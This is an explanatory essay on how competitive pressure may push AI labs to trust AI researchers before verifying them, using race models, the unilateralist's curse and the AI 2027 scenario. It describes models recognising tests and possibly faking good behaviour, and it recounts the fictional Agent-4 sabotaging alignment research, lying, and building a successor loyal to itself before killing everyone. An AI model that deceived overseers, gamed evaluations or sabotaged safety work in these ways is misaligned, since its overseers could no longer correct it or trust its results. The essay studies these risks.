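# Race pressure to trust AI researchers before they are verified

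## What deferring to AI researchers means and why speed tempts a lab to do it early

AI researchers are AI systems that do research, including the research that produces the next AI systems. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies (or "labs"), use them to write software, run experiments and interpret the results. This work includes capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, and alignment research, which tries to make them pursue what their developers and users intend. Human researchers can still check this work, but a lab that checks less moves faster. Many people who work on AI safety therefore worry that a lab will rely on its AI researchers before it has adequate grounds to.

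### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

A lab defers to its AI researchers, or hands over to them, when it lets them do the work and make the judgments without substantive human checks. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Greenblatt and Stastny, February 2026) gives a detailed account of deferring to AI systems that do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors, manage outside risks and make the strategic decisions. Under full deference, the lab trusts the AI with everything and has lost control of it, meaning that the lab's safeguards would fail if the AI were working against it. Both the trust and the loss of control come in degrees. A lab might accept its AI researchers' conclusions in one hard-to-check field while people still do the work in another. Greenblatt and Stastny expect task-by-task deference to matter well before any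 lab defers on everything.

In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, instead distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when they put AI systems in a position to do them serious harm and rely on the systems not to. They hand over decisions when the AI systems in practice determine what happens, even if a person still approves each step. A programmer who lets Anthropic's model Claude write most of a codebase, knowing that it could insert security holes nobody would notice, has handed over a little trust. If the programmer also stops choosing how to organise the code and accepts whatever Claude suggests, they have handed over some decisions too. Kokotajlo compares handing over decisions on a large scale to a child king relying on a grand vizier. The king's word is law, but studying the vizier is the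 better way to predict what the kingdom will do.

The distinction matters because a lab that has already handed over trust can still truthfully claim that humans make all its important decisions. Kokotajlo expects those in charge of AI programmes to hand over trust too early and decisions too late. A commenter on the post objected that the idea of handing over trust is vague, since the employees of any company could wreck it if they all chose to, yet nobody says its shareholders have handed over trust. The objection is fair when applied to whole economies, but the idea is easier to define inside a lab, where one can ask whether any person would notice if a given piece of research were wrong or if the AI had sabotaged it.

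### From writing code to judging a successor

Labs come to defer to AI researchers in steps, and the early steps are easy to check. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes several. Claude first wrote code that engineers specified, then ran experiments towards goals that people had set. In one recurring test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Nobody has to trust the model on this test, because the speedup can be timed and the correctness checks are automatic.

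Choosing which experiment to run next is harder to grade. Anthropic took 129 moments when its human researchers had taken an unproductive detour, showed models the work up to that point, and compared the models' proposed next steps with what the researchers had done. Mythos Preview had the better proposal 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the models' proposals were better only about 20% of the time. These comparisons themselves relied on AI judgment, because the judge was another Claude model, which could see how each session had ended.

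The last step is to let AI researchers judge whether their own successors are safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how a lab might get there. At first, AI researchers run tests and monitor models, while people set the targets and interpret the evidence. Later, the AI researchers invent the methods and measures and increasingly write the safety assessment too, while people act more like a funding body that reads reports on its grants. Each generation supplies the evidence that the next is trustworthy, and the next then helps assess the one after it. If the AI systems also design and build their successors, the process becomes recursive self-improvement, in which each generation builds a better one. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not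 inevitable.

### Why verification is slow

Verification means gathering evidence that people can rely on an AI's research and judgments, including those that are hard to grade. For capabilities research much of this is routine, because a lab can train a model, score it on a benchmark and try again. The equivalent test for alignment would give a powerful model a real opportunity to do harm and see whether it does, which a lab cannot safely do. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment research has to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models that researchers have deliberately made misbehave. Someone must then judge how much the substitute reveals about how a powerful model would act when it could do real harm. There is no known correct answer to check that judgment against, and experts may get it wrong in the same direction.

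Combining evidence from many papers is also difficult. Suppose an AI researcher writes ten papers that each find its successor is probably not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Ten independent findings would be strong evidence, but if all ten assume the same theory of how AI systems behave, an error in that theory could undermine them all, and a lab that counts them separately will be far too confident. Human science has the same weakness, but scientists usually find and correct their mistakes later. A mistaken safety assessment could lead a lab to put a misaligned model into use before anyone finds the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues add that training an AI on human approval tends to leave in its work the errors that human reviewers miss. All of these problems can arise even if the AI researcher is not scheming.

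A good test result may mean even less if the model is misaligned, because the model may recognise the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. Models sometimes mention the test outright. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 voiced awareness of an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of test samples, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of real traffic. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model voiced this awareness so often.

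How much this distorts results is less clear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models say they are in a test, it has little effect on their behaviour. Tests that imitate ordinary use also help, and in the GPT-5.2 work they brought the rate of test awareness to within 2.6 times that of real traffic. A model that recognises a test is therefore not necessarily faking, but the lab still has to rule out faking as an explanation of a good score, which takes work.

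A long record of good behaviour does not close the gap either. Clymer (2025), in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, imagines an AI that carries out six-month tasks safely but plans to defect once it gets the job of creating its successor. He thinks a lab might be able to detect such a plan. But Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) acknowledges that a lab can make its tests less reliable by repeatedly testing and retraining, because each round favours whatever passes, including a misaligned model that evades those tests. The essay suggests that many good and varied tests might stay reliable for thousands of rounds, but that with only two or three tests, an unlucky lab could go wrong after a handful of rounds. Building the larger set also takes time.

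A deferral is early if the lab makes it before the evidence that the AI is trustworthy meets the standard the lab would apply if it had no reason to hurry. This doesn't depend on the outcome, since a lab can defer early and be lucky, or meet a demanding standard and still be mistaken. Early deferral is hard to recognise from outside because nobody observes the standard the lab would apply without time pressure, and the field has no common standard to use instead. The alignment researchers interviewed for Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently, and of no consensus on what would be good enough. Probably the best available sign of early deferral is that a lab announces a requirement and later relaxes it without new evidence to justify the change.

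### Human checking as the bottleneck

Anthropic's figures show why the temptation grows as AI researchers improve. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In April Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a similar share of AI-written code for OpenAI, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By November Anthropic put Claude's share of its new code above 90%, according to *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold* (Linford, 2026).

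Lines of code measure quantity, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would without AI, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. But quantity still matters for checking, because somebody has to review those lines whether or not they are valuable. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck.

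The part of a process that nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, eight for research and two for human checking. Without AI, a lab that skips the checking saves a fifth of its time. If AI does the research eight times faster, the research takes one week and the whole project takes three, so skipping the check now saves two thirds of the time. Even an infinitely fast AI researcher could not bring the project below two weeks as long as people did the checking. The check is no less useful than before, and if the AI also produces more material to read, two weeks will no longer be enough. Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers under that kind of load to catch fewer mistakes.

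The Redwood Research post applies the same reasoning to deference. Whether an AI works 20 or 500 times faster than people may matter little if people first need several months to work out how to defer to it safely.

One response is to have AI do some of the checking. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. It is clearly useful as an addition to human review, but replacing human review with it would be a small deferral to AI, and someone would have to verify the reviewer.

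### Rivals, investors and research that speeds itself up

People in the field most often mention pressure from rivals. Booth (2026), in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research. A lab's lead is how many months of progress it is ahead of the next developer, and time spent on verification shortens that lead unless the others stop to verify too. *Putting up Bumpers* says that a thorough understanding of alignment could take many years and that, given the competition in the industry, labs cannot count on being able to wait that long before they start using AI researchers. Transformer found no chief executive who seemed willing to slow down unless everyone else did.

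Investors are a second source of pressure. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced a confidential draft filing for a public share offering, around the time of a $65 billion funding round that valued the company at $965 billion. A few days later, Fortune (2026) noted that the company was urging an industry-wide pause in AI development while preparing to go public. These facts don't show any investor asking for less verification. The pressure would be more indirect, because a company with such a valuation has to keep growing, and investors notice a delayed model much sooner than a skipped check. Greenblatt and Stastny observe that commercial incentives will lead companies to do some of the necessary work, because customers want reliable AI, but that these incentives give no short-term reward for a robust solution to scheming. A scheming model that is biding its time looks as good to customers as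 an honest one.

The third pressure would exist even for a lab with no rivals or shareholders. If AI researchers speed up the work that produces better AI researchers, each month of waiting forgoes more progress than the month before. The research speedup is how many times faster AI progress runs than it would without AI help. With a speedup of two, a lab that waits three months for verification forgoes six months of progress at the old pace, and with a speedup of four it forgoes twelve. Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier, according to an outside analysis covered in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within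 a year. If progress were that fast, every check would delay more of it, but wrongly trusting the AI that will build the next one would also do more harm.

### Good reasons to defer

A lab can also want to defer for reasons unrelated to race pressure. Faster research speeds up safety work too, and a trustworthy AI researcher could do alignment research that too few people are available to do. Refusing to use it would mean losing that work. It is unclear whether alignment research gains as much from AI help as capabilities research does. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment has more tasks that nobody can grade, which is a reason to doubt it. Greenblatt and Stastny expect the work of making deference go well to gain more from extra thinking, relative to extra computing power, than capabilities research does, which would favour it once AI makes thinking abundant.

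*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) helps separate the two sorts of reason. It models delegation to an AI as a choice that depends on how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match those of the person delegating, and what problems it can reach and solve. If their values differ at all, the person should be willing to delegate every decision only when the alignment is still near-perfect. A lab may therefore have good reason to let an AI run one kind of experiment but not to let it assess a successor.

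Those factors do not include a rival's progress or a share price, though both can still bear on whether to defer. Greenblatt and Stastny argue that a lab with very little time may do best to defer despite great risk, if a less careful developer would otherwise overtake it. Their argument concerns how much risk to accept and does not change the chance that the AI is trustworthy. A lab that raises its estimate of that chance because of a deadline has given way to pressure.

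## Fear of rivals in theory: the Armstrong race model and the AI 2027 scenario

A lab with rivals may check its AI researchers less thoroughly than it would if it were alone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of when this happens, and several later models of AI races build on it.

### How a race erodes precautions

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which it cannot change, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

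A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can gain a lot by dropping precautions when µ is small.

The model is easiest to solve when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the team's expected gain is εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case lowering safety adds ε to its chance of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop lowering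 safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. An extra rival makes each team less likely to win, so its precautions protect it less often, while it gains as much as before from cutting them. Enmity instead increases the gain from cutting precautions, because it makes a win worth more. The table gives the chance of disaster for these and other cases when µ = 1.

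| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A team that knows it is weak will rarely win, so it risks little by cutting precautions in the hope of catching up. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and it sets its level of safety according to its lead over the second team. It can take every precaution if the lead is large, but has to cut nearly all of them to stay ahead if the lead is small. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Labs in 2026 know much more about their own systems and can test each other's released models, which puts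 them nearer the right-hand column.

At low enmity, however, full information can be safer than private information, as the table shows. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if teams know only their own capability and µ is large, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team with little reason to cut corners.

AI researchers may be lowering µ, because a lab gains more by dropping human checks once AI has sped up the rest of the work, as in the ten-week project described earlier. In the model, every team drops its precautions entirely as µ approaches zero. But a research speedup could also raise µ if it spread the labs further apart, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

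Racing leaves the teams themselves worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to firms that promise in advance to share very large profits, and in its formula each team's expected payoff is proportional to the expected level of safety. With two ignorant teams at e = 1 and µ = 1, each team's expected payoff is 0.25 in equilibrium and would be 0.5 if both took every precaution. But if only one team took every precaution, it would win just one race in eight, and its expected payoff would fall to 0.125.

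### Deferring early as a move in the race

This model applies to deferring to AI researchers if verification is treated as the safety precaution. A lab's safety level is then roughly how much it checks its AI researchers before relying on them. The following example uses illustrative numbers that nobody has measured.

A lab can defer now or wait until it has verified more. If it defers now, it wins the race, and its AI is safe with chance p. If it waits, it keeps its lead with chance q, and its better-tested AI is then safe with chance v. Otherwise a rival wins, the rival's AI is safe with chance r, and the lab values that outcome at 1 − e. A safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0, so deferring is worth p and waiting is worth:

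qv + (1 − q)r(1 − e)

Let p = 0.80, v = 0.95, r = 0.70, e = 0.5 and q = 0.5. Waiting is then worth 0.475 + 0.175 = 0.65, less than the 0.80 from deferring now, so the lab defers early because of the rival. With no rival (q = 1), waiting would be worth 0.95 and the lab would wait.

If the lead is more secure, with q at 0.95, waiting is worth 0.92 and the lab waits. It also waits if q stays at 0.5 but the lab no longer cares who wins (e = 0), because waiting is then worth 0.825. This is only slightly better than not waiting, and an enmity of about 0.07 removes the advantage. At the original enmity of 0.5, the lab waits only if its chance of keeping its lead is above 75%.

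When e = 0, the value of each option is the chance that the race ends without a disaster, whoever wins. That chance is 82.5% if the lab waits and 80% if it defers, so a lab that defers out of enmity makes a disaster slightly more likely. But if r were 0.60, waiting would give only 77.5%, and even a lab with no wish to win should defer. Any lab can believe its rivals are careless, and that belief can justify deferring for the public's sake, so the lab needs evidence for its estimate of r as much as for its estimate of p.

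The lab in the example accepts a 20% chance of disaster. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials in a race between countries might likewise tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

The chance of keeping the lead also depends on what the rival does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing often describe, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side chooses. It argues that racing carries large risks for the racer, that its benefits may be smaller than people assume, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. The worked example supports this view at least partly, because a lab confident that its rival was also stopping to verify would have a higher q and would wait. Reliable information about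 a rival's restraint could therefore reduce the danger, even though information about a rival's capability increases the danger in the original model.

### The most optimistic lab moves first

The lab in the example knows p, but real labs have to estimate it and will disagree. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that such disagreement causes harm even among people who want only the common good. In the paper's model, N agents consider the same initiative. Each agent estimates the initiative's value with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The initiative happens if at least one agent goes ahead.

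If each agent has a chance m of wrongly approving a harmful initiative, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − m)^N. Suppose the initiative's true value is −1 and the agents' estimates of it are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. A single agent goes ahead about 16% of the time, but with four agents at least one does about half the time, because the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts.

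Several labs with comparable AI researchers are in a similar position. The lab that reads the evidence most optimistically defers first, which lowers every other lab's chance of keeping up. A lab with an accurate estimate of p may then defer too because of the first lab's mistake.

The comparison isn't exact, because the curse assumes that the initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it and that the agents' errors are independent. Labs have different models, some of which may be safer than others. They also use similar tests, so their errors are likely to overlap. This makes it less likely that at least one lab is fooled, but more likely that all of them are.

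Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each agent should ask what the initiative is probably worth, assuming everyone else has judged it too risky. In one version of their model, an agent should act only if it estimates the value at above 0.54 when there are two agents, and above 1 when there are four. A lab should therefore demand stronger evidence the more labs there are, which is the opposite of what competition encourages. Bostrom and colleagues also propose a broader principle of conformity, which discourages acting alone against the judgment of others. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points to their own concession that the historical record doesn't clearly support this principle. That is a fair objection to conformity as a general habit, but not a reason to trust the highest of several uncertain safety estimates.

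The curse also affects agreements to wait that every lab has to join. One refusal ruins such an agreement, and the lab most confident in its AI is the most likely to refuse.

### What later models change

The 2013 model has one winner, known odds and a single choice, so nobody can learn anything by waiting. The race in *To regulate or not* (2019) takes many rounds. Safe participants give up some of their payoff and move at normal speed, while unsafe ones keep it and move faster. The risk falls only on the unsafe participant, so the model fits a company ruined by its own faulty product better than it fits a loss of control over AI.

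People behave roughly as the race models predict, at least in a simple game. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Appetite for risk did not fully explain the unsafe choices, which also depended on early behaviour, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind. A two-person game is very different from a company's decision about whether to trust its AI.

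Theorists disagree about whether a worse catastrophe would make racers slow down. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two players race however large the catastrophe is. Both suffer it whoever causes it, so its size cancels out when each decides whether to move first. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time. A low risk of disaster sustains perpetual racing, but a high risk rules it out, though hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace.

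A lab's choice depends heavily on whether waiting makes a disaster less likely. In the worked example it does, cutting the chance from 20% to 17.5%. A lab that valued a disaster at anything worse than −6, instead of 0, would wait even with e = 0.5 and q = 0.5. A disaster valued at −6 is 7 worse than winning safely, while a rival's safe win is 0.5 worse, so a lab that doesn't wait on those odds is treating a disaster as at most 14 times as bad as losing to a safe rival.

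Gan also offers his own model, in which three labs progress from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to capabilities research, and its safety knowledge grows every month. A year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. When the labs race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set how much computing power they devoted to capabilities research so as to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%.

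Waiting helps in this model because what labs learn early protects them later. But a slower lab also spends more months with dangerous systems in use, so going slower would increase the total risk if the labs learned nothing in that time. In the worked example, a lab can expect v to be higher than p only if it uses the delay to verify.

The model also drops the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. Instead, a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain. This weakens the case for deferring to unverified AI researchers to beat a careless rival, because the lab that defers adds a risk of its own while the rival's AI remains dangerous for as long as the race lasts.

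Gan compares racing with a common rule that binds every lab, and estimates how much of the extra risk from racing comes from the contest for first place rather than from each lab ignoring the harm it may do to the others. The estimate depends on which of the two he removes first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the extra risk if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% if that chance is 25%. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than under the common rule.

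These figures come from a scenario, not from measurements of real labs. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that labs would spend half their computing power on research. The model can therefore show how strong the contest would have to be to explain that speed, but not that it is that strong. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no contest, however strong, produces the assumed result.

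Gan broadly agrees with the 2013 model about the number of racers, finding that each lab races harder when there are more of them. His result on openness is compatible with the older model's, though the two appear to conflict. He finds that if every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Teams in the older model learn how strong their rivals are, whereas Gan's labs share the findings that make them strong. He notes that real publication is late and partial, and that it also helps foreign rivals.

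### The committee's choice in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario in which an American company, OpenBrain, has to decide whether to trust its AI researchers before they are verified. It illustrates what the evidence about an AI might look like and who would judge it, which a payoff formula can't do. OpenBrain automates its own research with a series of AI systems. By September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human, and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

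In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-4 is misaligned and is sabotaging some of the alignment research that might expose it. OpenBrain's researchers don't know this, but they have several clues, none of which proves that it is scheming. When an older model, Agent-3, adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to do them badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover, though the probes are known to give false alarms. And when the researchers test their methods on deliberately misaligned models, they find that the methods could not reliably detect or remove any scheming in Agent-4.

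In AI 2027, the safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, go back to Agent-3 and build a more transparent successor. After someone leaks the team's memo to the press, the decision goes to an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. Opponents argue that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead. The chief executive proposes a compromise that would add safety training and closer monitoring but let work continue at almost full speed.

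By this time, OpenBrain trusts Agent-4 with much of the company's daily operation and its cybersecurity, and the monitors checking Agent-4's code are less capable than it is. The committee is deciding whether to withdraw that trust, which is harder than withholding it in the first place because the company now depends on the system under suspicion.

The story then divides. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain edits the document that describes how the model should behave and retrains Agent-4 a little. The warning signs disappear, but the problem remains. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Officials come to rely on Agent-5, and the AI eventually kills everyone.

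In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. They question isolated copies, catch them in contradictory lies and shut Agent-4 down. The replacement reasons in readable English, but it speeds up research only about 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4. OpenBrain's lead starts to shrink, so the US government forces OpenBrain's main American competitors to give it most of their computing power, which raises q in the worked example.

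Humans keep control in this ending, but the pressure to defer to AI systems early continues. Months later OpenBrain has a superintelligent model, and other AI systems did most of its safety assessment. Some of OpenBrain's alignment researchers beg for more time, but the company goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind. The company is lucky that the model turns out to be aligned.

### What the scenario can show, and what its authors have revised

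A scenario can show that a series of events is coherent, and AI 2027 makes it plausible that when the evidence against an AI is real but ambiguous, a nearby rival gives decision-makers a reason to interpret it generously. The lab in the worked example accepts a known risk, whereas OpenBrain's leaders persuade themselves that the risk is smaller than it is.

AI 2027 can't show how often a committee would wrongly trust an AI like Agent-4. The scenario makes Agent-4 misaligned, so the committee that trusts it is bound to be wrong. If Agent-4 had been written as trustworthy, the same evidence and the same vote could have led to a story about a false alarm. AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, which helps make the behaviour realistic, but the outcome is still not data. It presents its story as one of many possible futures, says the forecast becomes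 much more uncertain after 2026, and doesn't recommend either ending.

They have revised the dates several times. Co-author Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, when the scenario was published, that 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but that his median had already moved to 2028. During 2025 they pushed back their forecasts for an AI that fully automates coding, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

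*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that by summer 2026 real progress was running at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It says the scenario seems to have been wrong about China, which did not appear to have merged its AI projects or made acquiring computing power a top priority. It still considers the scenario's six-month Chinese lag for mid-2026 basically right. One index of capabilities put the gap at about four months, though the update suggests the real gap was larger.

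A change to OpenBrain's domestic rivals matters more for deferral. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variant of AI 2027, has two other companies trail OpenBrain by only one month, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. The project also doubts that OpenBrain could simply shut Agent-4 down, as it does in the original slowdown ending. Both changes make it harder for the company to stop and check its AI.

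In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040*, which recommends that the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen told Axios, in its *First look* (2026), that the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The plan would ban rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. It would also make leading labs' training methods public and let companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability. In the 2013 model, evenly matched teams that know each other's strength take the fewest precautions, so the plan depends on the ban holding.

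## The argument that a lab with a short lead should hand over early

In the worked example, if a rival's AI is dangerous enough, even a lab that doesn't care about winning does better to defer. In their Redwood Research post, Greenblatt and Stastny argue that when time is short, a lab should defer to AI systems that are only slightly more capable than the job requires. They don't argue for this at length, and they say that buying more time would be much better. But the argument depends on specific premises, each of which could be false.

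### The premises

The argument concerns a lab that is a month to a year ahead of its nearest rival, means well and broadly understands its situation. It can spend the lead on training more capable models, on testing and improving existing ones, or on letting them work. The argument doesn't apply if the lab's leaders are reckless, like those Greenblatt and Stastny describe who would rather have a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% chance of AI takeover, than a 20% chance of building it with no such risk.

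The argument also depends on something dangerous happening when the lead runs out. The usual example is that a less careful rival builds an AI it can't control. This premise is false if the rival has a setback, a government intervenes or the labs agree to slow down.

The remaining safety work may take far longer than the lead. If the lead is three months and human researchers would need 25 to 125 years to learn how to make much more powerful AI safe, the work would take 100 to 500 times as long as the lead. Nobody has measured how long the work would take, and it could take much less time if existing methods need only modest improvement. Even a correct estimate could be misleading if much of the work consists of waiting for experiments that faster thinking can't shorten.

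AI researchers would have to work at that pace. A model that thinks 50 times faster than a person, never sleeps and works alongside 100,000 copies of itself might manage it on work that is easy to divide among them. There would probably be enough copies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that a model uses roughly 500,000 to do a day's worth of human research. That would equal the output of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level models cost no more to run than today's. But the models would also need good judgment. If they are worse than the best human experts at the vague and philosophical parts of alignment research, 100,000 of them could spend three months pursuing the wrong approach.

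Human oversight would remove most of the AI researchers' speed advantage. To check a new line of conceptual research, people have to read it, learn its methods and develop a feel for them, which can take almost as long as doing the research. If checking limited the speedup to 10 times, three months would yield two and a half years of work, a tenth of the lowest estimate of what is needed. Better oversight methods would weaken this premise. For example, two AI systems could argue opposite sides of a question so that a person could judge it faster. But such methods would have to allow a speedup of at least 100 times to meet even the lowest estimate in three months.

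Greenblatt and Stastny expect more capable models to be more likely to scheme and harder to catch. A lab that gives up on thorough checking should therefore trust the weakest model that can do the job, ideally one no smarter than top human experts. Such a model might already work more than 30 times faster than those experts. But larger models might scheme less. Poor grading is one suspected cause of misalignment, and if larger models can learn from fewer examples, a lab could train them on a small set of tasks that people have graded carefully.

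If all these premises hold, close oversight protects the lab from its own AI but leaves it unable to deal with the outside danger in time, and handing over can lower the total risk. Hesitating can also make things worse. A lab that waits too long may find that its current model can no longer finish the work, and train a stronger one to catch up. That uses up more of the lead and leaves the lab with a model it has more reason to distrust.

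### What "early" means here

"Early" here means early in the growth of AI capability, so handing over early need not mean skipping verification. Greenblatt and Stastny would spend most of the lead on human work to make the handover safer and leave the AI systems a smaller part of it. If the lab has prepared well, they put the chance that the AI systems then manage the remaining risks with perhaps one month of lead at ">90%?" (their question mark).

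However, the argument has the lab hand over when doing so looks better than its alternatives, rather than when the evidence meets a fixed standard. The deadline therefore lowers the amount of evidence the lab requires, which makes this a form of early deferral. Greenblatt and Stastny accept that as time runs out, handing over may look better than the alternatives while it is still extremely risky. With little enough time, they write, it could make sense to hand over even to AI systems that are probably scheming.

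### Why an intelligence explosion would add to the pressure

The deadline could arrive much sooner if AI progress starts to accelerate itself. Chan and colleagues, who include people at OpenAI and Anthropic, explain the condition for this with a simple model. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same computers do twice as much research. Once AI does all the research, the effective number of researchers is proportional to A. More researchers make progress faster, to a degree given by λ. But each improvement is harder to find than the last, to a degree given by β. The growth rate of A is then proportional to:

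A^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. Economists usually write this as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is 1.2, doubling the effort makes the software 2.3 times as efficient, which is more than enough to double the effort again. If r is 0.8, the software becomes only 1.7 times as efficient, and progress slows down.

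Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research, though two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. Averaging the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, AI progress is ten times faster than today after about a year and a half. The historical data come from years when computing power was growing fast, which may have made software research look more productive than it would be with a fixed stock of computers.

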